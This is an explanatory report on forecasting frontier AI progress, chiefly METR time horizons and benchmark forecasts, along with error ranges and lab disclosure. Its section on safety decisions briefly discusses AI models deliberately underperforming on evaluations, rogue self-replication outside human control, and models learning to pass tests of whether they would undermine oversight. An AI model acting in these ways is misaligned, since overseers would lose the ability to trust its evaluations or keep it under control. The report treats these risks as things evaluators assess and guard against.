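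$$\text{error} = \log_2\frac{\text{outcome}}{\text{forecast}}$$

A positive error means that the forecast was too low. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, its time horizon of 110 minutes was the record. Seven months later, the record on the same tasks was 289 minutes. The three rules would have done as follows:

| Rule | Forecast for November 2025 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 110 minutes | 1.39 |
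| Old trend, doubling every seven months | 220 minutes | 0.39 |
| Recent trend, doubling every four months | 370 minutes | −0.36 |

Both trend forecasts missed by about a quarter as much as a forecast of no change would have. The outcome fell almost exactly between the two trends, so this one case gives no reason to prefer either.

A fair back-test uses only what forecasters knew at the time. In October 2024 the record was 30 minutes, and it had been doubling about every eight months since March 2023. Extending that trend to November 2025 gives 92 minutes, less than a third of the true figure. A four-month doubling time gives 285 minutes, which is nearly perfect, but nobody could have known to choose that rate in October 2024.

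Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on their capability scores. A straight line fitted at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores, probably because reasoning models were about to arrive. They chose that date because it was close to the worst possible time to make a forecast.

They also used simulated data to test how soon a forecaster could notice a change of pace. With realistic noise, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. A forecaster who switched to a steeper trend line at the first sign of acceleration would often have been wrong.

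### A method that predicts scores from release dates

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to predict the benchmark scores of the best models. Published in February 2025, it includes both a back-test and a forecast for January 2026.

The simplest methods fit an S-shaped curve directly from a model's release date, or from the computing power used to train it, to its benchmark score. The two-step methods first predict a general measure of ability $z$ from the release date $x$, and then predict the score from that ability:

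$$z = cx + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $\sigma(ecx + ed + f)$, the same kind of curve that the direct method fits, but the two-step method can use more data. Only a few models set records on any one benchmark, so a direct fit has few points. The two-step method fits the first equation to record-setters and the second to every available model, assuming that ability and score are related in the same way for weak and strong models.

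Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of ability. One, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures how models differ overall. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Elo ratings don't saturate, but they are meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

For the back-test, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. This is called an expanding window. They calculated the error only for models at the frontier, as the root mean square

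$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{predicted}_i-\text{actual}_i)^2}$$

An RMSE of 0.1 is a typical miss of ten percentage points.

| Path to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The path from release date through PC-1 performed best, followed by the one from release date through Elo. Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their real forecasts because nearly every frontier model had a rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark scores needed to compute PC-1. Release dates were also easier to get than training compute, which labs had mostly stopped publishing.

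Some test periods in the back-test lasted only two months, so it provides little evidence about forecast errors after a year. The comparison also omits a rule that predicts no change, which can be hard to beat over two months.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The real forecasts were less accurate than the back-test. AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter, had collected forecasts of 2025 progress on the same benchmarks from a separate group of 421 people, so a formula can be compared directly with human judgment. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

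| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

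A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches the level of human experts. The outcome is based on Gemini 3 Pro's results on only five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher.

Every forecast in the table was more accurate than assuming no change. The formula was slightly better than the survey median on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but much worse on RE-Bench. Across the first two benchmarks its RMSE was 12 percentage points, compared with 9.5 in the back-test. On RE-Bench it predicted less than a quarter of the actual improvement. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their data came almost entirely from models built before reasoning training became common, and that progress might therefore be faster than they expected.

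These are their "high-elicitation" forecasts, which assume a scaffold tuned to get the best from the model, except for RE-Bench, where METR had made little such effort. They also forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench with a plain scaffold. Only a run with the same plain scaffold would test those fairly, so the record scores can't be used. The scaffold can make a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

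Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when RE-Bench scores would reach the expert level. Their best guess was December 2026, about a year too late. Their 95% interval did include the actual date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, and an interval that wide was likely to include it.

Epoch AI looked at the reasons survey respondents gave for their forecasts. On Cybench, some had relied on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected labs to avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected the score to rise quickly through the steep part of its curve to about 90%. By the end of the year, models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many.

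An out-of-date starting point can also make a forecast too low. The respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the true figure gives $19.2 billion, so the correct starting figure would have removed some of the error, but most of it came from underestimating growth.

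The survey also included yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The forecasts' Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), was 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill, but they did clearly better where they had a series of past scores to extend.

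### Eighteen months of forecasts that were mostly too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts and those of several groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

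In August 2025 Todd joined the forecasting panel LEAP, where he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before that. Both of his forecasts were above the panel's average.

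Todd did better on METR's 80% time horizon. Most panellists expected it to reach about three hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached that in April. Todd had predicted six hours, with a range of five to nine, and in October he thought that was on track. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading labs may turn out too high.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step in ability as going from 10% to 20%, but it looks much smaller on a graph.

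FrontierMath shows how much the second mistake can cost. The S-shaped curve becomes a straight line if the forecaster plots the log-odds of the score $p$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The public record rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025. If it had kept gaining the same number of percentage points each month, it would have reached about 70% in September 2026. Constant growth in log-odds would have given 91%, close to the actual 94%. The log-odds forecast is sensitive to the starting score, though. Starting 2025 at 24%, the score of OpenAI's unreleased o3 preview, would have lowered the forecast to 55%.

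Progress in research mathematics was a bigger surprise than any benchmark result. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. He couldn't determine the size of that gap from the benchmark trend.

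Forecasters made errors in their ranges as well as their central forecasts. In two of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell outside his interval, both times because he had expected too little. Carlini (2025), a machine-learning researcher, asked readers for 90% intervals on questions about AI. On an example question, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no single value fell inside more than half of them, so at most half the readers could be right. The same overconfidence appeared on every question, which is a reason not to assume that a stated 90% range will hold nine times out of ten.

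### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, published her forecast for the following year on 14 January 2026. Her median time horizon for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later with a measured horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for the previous record. Even on the four-month trend, the horizon would have been less than eight hours by then. On 5 March Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too low. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but the results on individual tasks impressed her. Of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was a horizon of more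 than 100 hours.

That guess is close to what the recent trend implies if the 12-hour score was right. Doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 12 hours in early February would reach 96 hours by the end of December. If the true horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, it would reach only 43 hours.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. At a 3.6-month doubling time, that would grow to about 35 hours by the end of the year. If these figures are taken at face value, the January median was nearly right, the outcome will probably fall inside Cotra's range, and the March revision was about three times too high.

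That verdict is uncertain because the tasks changed. Cotra was forecasting the horizon on the kinds of software tasks METR used in January, while the 27-hour figure came from new, harder ones. METR's January revision had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so a different set of tasks can change the result. For her March figure to be correct, models' horizons would have to be nearly three times as long on the old kinds of task as on the new ones. That is a large difference, but nobody can rule it out, because the old set doesn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

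Cotra anticipated this difficulty in March, when she wrote that METR might struggle to create enough similar tasks to measure models through the end of the year. She made her new guess conditional on such a measurement being possible. Her January forecast was closer to the published number than her March guess, but it is still unclear whether it was also closer to the quantity she meant to predict.

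### METR's upper limit for OpenAI

METR made a six-month forecast in November 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. This fell between the seven-month and four-month trends and inside the 95% interval of both. METR had already written in its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers June to August, that progress may have been faster than the long-term trend.

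The forecast was meant to show how capable OpenAI's models might become in a bad case, so METR estimated an upper limit. It resampled its data to get many plausible growth rates and time horizons for the current model, then extended each combination forward. For April 2026, it used the 97.5th percentile of the results, which was 13 hours 25 minutes.

Unusually, METR also allowed for unreleased models. It treated the model as if it had existed 60 days earlier, in case OpenAI was already using something as capable internally. A four-month doubling time turns 2 hours 42 minutes into 6.4 hours over five months, or 9.1 hours with the extra two months of progress. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. It later received confidential information that made it confident in a limit of 20 hours.

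METR forecast that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would reach at most 13 hours by April, assuming no major breakthrough. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came close to that limit by February. This suggests that the limit would have been too low for frontier models as a whole, but it doesn't refute a forecast about OpenAI's models alone. Scoring the forecast fairly would require the time horizon of OpenAI's best model in April, including internal models, and METR still listed GPT-5.5 as unmeasured in mid-2026.

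The old tasks could hardly have tested the limit. METR estimated that even a hypothetical agent matching the best score any existing model had achieved on each task would have a horizon of only about 10 hours. The larger task set that METR introduced in January made longer horizons measurable, but it also put the later scores on a different scale from the forecast.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

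A forecast of public models can be too low because the forecaster extended an old, slower trend, because labs had strong models that outsiders didn't know about, or because the forecaster lowered the estimate out of caution. These causes can occur together, but they can be partly separated using the evidence.

Unreleased models are the easiest explanation to rule out as the main cause of the apparent speedup. They make public progress look faster only while the release lag is shrinking. For a true doubling time of seven months to look like 3.6, the lag would have had to shrink by 0.94 months every month, or almost 23 months over two years. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, and no known case comes near 23.

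Changes in release lag could still explain part of a single forecast's error. If the leading lab cut its lag from six months to two during a one-year forecast, the public frontier would gain four extra months of progress. At a seven-month doubling time, the frontier would end the year about one and a half times as high as expected. The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 could include such an effect, along with measurement noise and genuinely faster progress, and public data can't separate them.

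Forecasts can be too low because they rely on an older trend or because forecasters are cautious. The formula of Pimpale and colleagues helps separate these causes because it only fits a curve to past data. It was 16 points too low on Cybench, so caution can't fully explain why the survey median was 20 points too low. On RE-Bench, the formula was far too low while the survey median was nearly right, probably because the people surveyed had noticed the promise of reasoning models, which hardly appeared in the data behind the curve.

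Differences between groups are better evidence of caution. Superforecasters and AI experts who answer the same question in the same month have the same public evidence and know equally little about what labs are hiding, so the superforecasters' lower answers must come from how they used the evidence. They may have given more weight to the rule that dramatic change is rare, which serves them well in geopolitics.

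Company leaders, unlike outside forecasters, can see their own unreleased models. They predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately, but we can't tell from Todd's scoring whether this was because of that knowledge or because they tend to be optimistic and progress happened to be fast.

When a forecast is too low, it is hardest to tell whether the forecaster was cautious or relied on an old slope in cases like Todd's and Cotra's, where the forecaster knew of both trends and chose something in between. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and a four-month one by 8. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 5.1, which is too low by a factor of about 1.6 if the faster trend continues, but was a reasonable choice for someone who thought the two trends equally likely.

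Some forecasters predicted a return to the slower pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth at about ten times a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing power. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, since a 3.6-month doubling time is still growth of about ten times a year, but the forecast also covers 2027 and could still prove right.

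It is much harder for outsiders to tell why forecasts of progress inside labs were wrong. Lifland and colleagues were among the most aggressive forecasters, yet METR's findings at Anthropic put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario some of them published in 2025. Todd cites an estimate that events overall had moved at 70 to 90% of that scenario's speed. Both can be true, since they measure different things. But METR couldn't publish most of the evidence behind its estimate, so other forecasters can't check whether their errors came from a wrong model of research or only from a lack of data.

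### Which forecasts people hear about

The forecasts in this comparison aren't a random sample. Cotra returned to hers after seven weeks because a new model had made it look wrong. Todd chose to review a period of unusually fast progress. Forecasters whose predictions are roughly on track have less reason to review them publicly, and few people read those reviews when they do.

The AI Digest respondents weren't typical either. Most found the survey through the publisher's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. They followed AI closely and expected rapid progress, and they forecast benchmark results well in a year when progress was rapid. The same expectations would have made their forecasts too high in a slow year.

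Greenblatt had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, but he hadn't seen it by August and lengthened his timelines. Fifteen months later, METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled. A review of past forecasts would have found more optimists wrong in August 2025 than in October 2026.

The number of questions also makes the record look larger than it is. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, because the same new models improve all of them. If each pair of five forecasts has errors with a correlation $\rho$, the average of the five is only as informative as

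$$\frac{5}{1+4\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. Most of the forecasts that were too low also cover the same period, after the change of pace in 2024, so together they amount to only a few independent tests of whether people generally underestimate AI.

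## Working out a six-month forecast and its error range

The error range in a six-month forecast of METR's time horizon matters as much as the central figure. The example in this section runs from 20 November 2026, when METR published its latest results, to 20 May 2027.

### Stating the target

The forecast needs a question that someone can settle later, such as "What is the highest 50% time horizon that METR will measure, on the long tasks with checkable answers that it added in November, for any model the public can use by 20 May 2027?" METR often publishes a score weeks after a release, so the forecaster should accept scores that arrive by the end of July. The question should lapse if METR changes its tasks again without re-testing the older models.

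The forecast horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. If the success curve has a steepness of about 0.6, the average in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a forecast of 86 hours at 50% success implies about 17 hours at 80%. The kind of task matters even more. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

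There may also be no good measurement to settle the question. In its January 2026 task set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Timing two people on each of fifty 86-hour tasks would take 8,600 hours of skilled work.

Cotra doubts that time horizons will stay meaningful at this length. An 86-hour task is about two weeks of full-time work, and people can usually split a project that long into parts. If a model can manage the parts and keep good records, it may be able to keep working on projects of almost any size, and its horizon could rise very quickly. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task. One of her colleagues has instead proposed measuring how long a large team would need, which would be a different target with its own trend line.

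### The central forecast

The forecast should start from the fitted line's value on 20 November rather than from the latest record, which is probably too high because lucky scores are more likely to set records. Suppose three labs release equally capable models, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest of the three scores will be 34% too high on average. Extending the line from that score keeps the full error, so a forecast that should be 86 hours becomes 115.

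For example, a forecast that started from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour score, instead of the four-month trend, would have been at least 50% higher at every later date.

The record in May will partly reflect luck too. A line fitted to past records already includes the usual amount of luck, so it suits a forecast of the next published record but slightly overstates what the model can really do.

The example uses 27 hours as the height of the line. Kinniment and colleagues give this as the top of the range for public models, so the real line may be lower. If it is a quarter of a doubling lower, at 23 hours, every forecast that follows is 16% lower.

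Six months at a 3.6-month doubling time is 1.67 doublings, which takes 27 hours to 86. For the internal frontier, the forecaster adds the release lag, assumed here to be three months, and reads the public line nine months ahead instead of six:

| Doubling time | Public frontier, May 2027 | Internal frontier, May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 86 hours | 153 hours |
| 4 months | 76 hours | 128 hours |
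| 7 months | 49 hours | 66 hours |

The recent pace is the best default over six months, so the central forecasts are 86 hours for public models and 153 for internal ones.

### The error range in doublings

Errors in time horizons multiply, so they are easier to add up in doublings than in hours. Each doubling also seems to represent roughly the same increase in difficulty throughout the relevant range. Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks that take humans more than 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, although they studied no tasks longer than 30 hours.

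The sizes below are standard deviations. They are judgments based on past data, and another forecaster could reasonably choose somewhat different ones.

*Slope.* Fitting a line to six record-setting models released three months apart leaves a slope error of about 0.25 doublings over six months. Rounding this up to 0.30 allows for some change in the pace. One standard deviation either way corresponds to doubling times of 3.1 and 4.4 months. The error grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, so it is 0.45 doublings for the internal frontier, which requires projecting nine months of growth.

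Models scatter around even a perfect trend line. With an error of 0.50, a typical record-setter scores above or below the line by a factor of about 1.4.

*Measurement.* METR considers its choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, and says it often makes a score uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by another 14%. Much of this error is already in the scatter, because a badly measured model appears as a dot far from the line. But all models attempt the same tasks, so some of the error shifts several recent dots together and doesn't appear as scatter. The example adds 0.40 for that part.

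*Release lag* affects only the internal forecast. A mean lag of three months with a standard deviation of 1.5 months puts nearly all lags between zero and six months, which is how long OpenAI held GPT-4 before release. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that standard deviation is 0.42 doublings.

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the forecaster combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For the public forecast:

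$$\sqrt{0.30^2+0.50^2+0.40^2} = 0.71$$

| Source of error | Public forecast | Internal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Scatter of models around the line | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Measurement error shared by recent models | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Release lag | – | 0.42 |
| Combined | 0.71 | 0.89 |

A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way. To turn this back into hours, the forecaster multiplies and divides the central figure by

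$$2^{\,1.645 \times 0.71} \approx 2.2$$

The 90% range is then 38 to 192 hours for the public frontier and 56 to 420 hours for the internal frontier. Each range extends the same number of doublings above and below its centre, so in hours the top is much further from the centre than the bottom.

All three central forecasts for public models, including the 49 hours from a seven-month doubling time, fall inside the public range. Scatter accounts for half of the variance (the sum of the squared errors) and slope error for less than a fifth, so better evidence on the pace of progress would narrow a six-month forecast very little. At twelve months the slope error doubles to 0.60 and becomes the largest of the three errors.

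### Errors that move together

The root of the sum of squares is too small when errors tend to have the same sign. Slope and shared measurement error probably do. If METR's long tasks happen to suit the newest models, the recent end of the line will be too high, and this also makes the line too steep. For two errors $a$ and $b$ with correlation $\rho$, the combined error is

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2+2\rho ab}$$

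If the slope and measurement errors have a correlation of 0.5, the public forecast's total error rises from 0.71 to 0.79, and its 90% range widens to 35–210 hours. The internal forecast's range becomes 50–470 hours.

The errors in slope and lag are also connected. If labs have been shortening their release delays, the public trend line is too steep and the assumed lag is too long, and both errors make the internal forecast too high. This connection is harder to quantify because few release lags are known. The calculations below use the simpler ranges, which treat all the errors as independent, but a careful forecaster would quote the wider ranges.

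### A withheld release

The range so far assumes that labs keep releasing their best models as usual. If they stop, the public record stays at 27 hours, however good the internal models become. A forecaster shouldn't account for this possibility by widening the range in both directions, because withholding a model can't raise the public record.

It is better to estimate separately the probability that no lab releases a record-setting model before 20 May. If that probability is 10%, the chance of a record of 38 hours or less rises from 5% to 14.5%. The median of the combined forecast falls only from 86 hours to 80, but the 90% range now runs from 27 hours to 187. The internal forecast doesn't change.

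The 10% is only an example. Any one of the leading labs can raise the public record, so all of them would have to hold back to keep it from rising. If three labs each have a 40% chance of holding back, independently, the chance that all three do is 6.4%. The chance is higher if they respond to the same incident or new law.

A slowdown in training needs its own scenario because it delays internal models as well as public ones. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. If the whole industry lost two months of progress before May, the central forecasts would fall to 58 hours for public models and 104 for internal ones. Lifland and colleagues make their forecast of automated AI research conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown.

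### Extrapolation in safety decisions

Evaluators use such forecasts to decide how long a safety conclusion will stay valid. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its assessment of GPT-5 as a big step forward in judging whether new or near-future models could cause a catastrophic loss of control. METR concluded that incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or rogue replication, in which an AI copies itself and operates outside human control.

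An assessment like this relies on the test scores fairly measuring the model's abilities. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to METR's "assurance checklist" of questions also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable further work.

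Three months later, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and checked whether it counted as incremental development. METR found no changes that mattered for risk in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could access and do. The model's time horizon was also on trend. METR therefore judged it a low-risk improvement, relying largely on the earlier GPT-5 assessment.

The time horizon was a fairly weak part of that check. Its 95% interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, wide enough to include both GPT-5's score and a score 2.5 times as high. The measurement couldn't distinguish no progress at all from a doubling every two and a half months, so much of the argument had to depend on the findings about architecture and training.

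A safety margin has to cover both future growth and models that labs may already be using. Suppose evaluators consider a time horizon of $H$ dangerous, the next assessment is $s$ months away, and labs are $L$ months ahead of the public. If $\sigma$ is the combined error in doublings, the highest public score that still leaves only a 2.5% chance of an internal model above $H$ is

$$\frac{H}{2^{\,(s+L)/d\;+\;1.96\,\sigma}}$$

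The internal forecast allows 2.5 doublings for growth and 1.74 for error, a combined factor of about 19. If the dangerous level were 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, public models would have to stay below 8.5 hours. Opus 4.6 scored above that in February 2026, though on METR's older tasks.

More frequent assessments help a great deal. Monthly assessments lower the factor to about six and raise the limit to 25 hours. Testing the best internal model directly also helps, because it removes the lag and its uncertainty from the calculation. With six months between assessments, the limit for that model would be 19 hours.

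A stronger model may already be in use. On 23 September, METR judged from tests and information supplied by Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, though unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR (2026) published a summary of this judgment 47 days later, on 9 November, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it. At the recent pace, horizons grow by about a third in that time.

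This kind of calculation cannot show that a model below the limit is safe. There is no agreed time horizon at which AI becomes dangerous, and Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on risk even a few months ahead. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned in training to do well on tests of this. The margin accounts only for how much more capable models may become before the next check.

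### Which disclosure would help most

Cotra proposes making the evidence about risk public. She thinks it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" safety claims, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could check. METR has also published a proposal for giving the public better information about the danger of losing control of advanced AI. Its work at Anthropic shows why more public information is needed. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

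For a forecast of the internal frontier, the error table makes it possible to compare what different disclosures would be worth.

If every lab published the date when its staff first got each model, the uncertainty about the lag between internal use and public release might fall from 1.5 months to half a month. Forecasters would still have to estimate an unreleased model's ability by extending the trend line for public models, because the date doesn't show how good the model is.

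Index scores for unreleased models would directly measure how far labs' internal models are ahead of their public ones. If each lab reported scores for its best internal and public models on one scale, the gap between them might be uncertain by two points. At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, that is 0.8 months of progress, or 0.23 doublings. The slope would then matter only for the six months ahead, instead of nine, which would cut the error from the slope from 0.45 to 0.30 doublings.

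Knowing how much computing was used would help less, because the same amount can give very different results, as Anthropic's comparatively cheap 2026 models suggest. The table assumes it would reduce the slope error by a fifth, which may be too high.

| What labs disclose | Combined error in doublings | 90% range for the internal frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.89 | 56 to 420 hours |
| Computing used | 0.84 | 58 to 400 hours |
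| Internal deployment dates | 0.79 | 62 to 378 hours |
| Internal index scores | 0.74 | 65 to 357 hours |

Index scores narrow the range most, but only slightly more than deployment dates do, and the difference depends on the assumed errors. The better reason to use them is that they would reveal a strong model that a lab never releases. Dates for released models can't reveal such a model, and the standard range doesn't allow for one.

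The scores would need dates and would need to come from a test that all the leading labs share. Anthropic's AECI scores are dated but don't come from a shared test. The models also need clear labels. Readers such as dprkay could only guess what "Model 3 Early" on METR's graph was until METR's November summary confirmed that it was an early Mythos 5.2.

Even with index scores from every lab, the top of the forecast range would be more than five times the bottom. About three quarters of the remaining variance would come from scatter and measurement error. To reduce the measurement error, evaluators need more long tasks with reliable data on how long they take humans. Labs could help pay for these tasks without revealing anything about their models.
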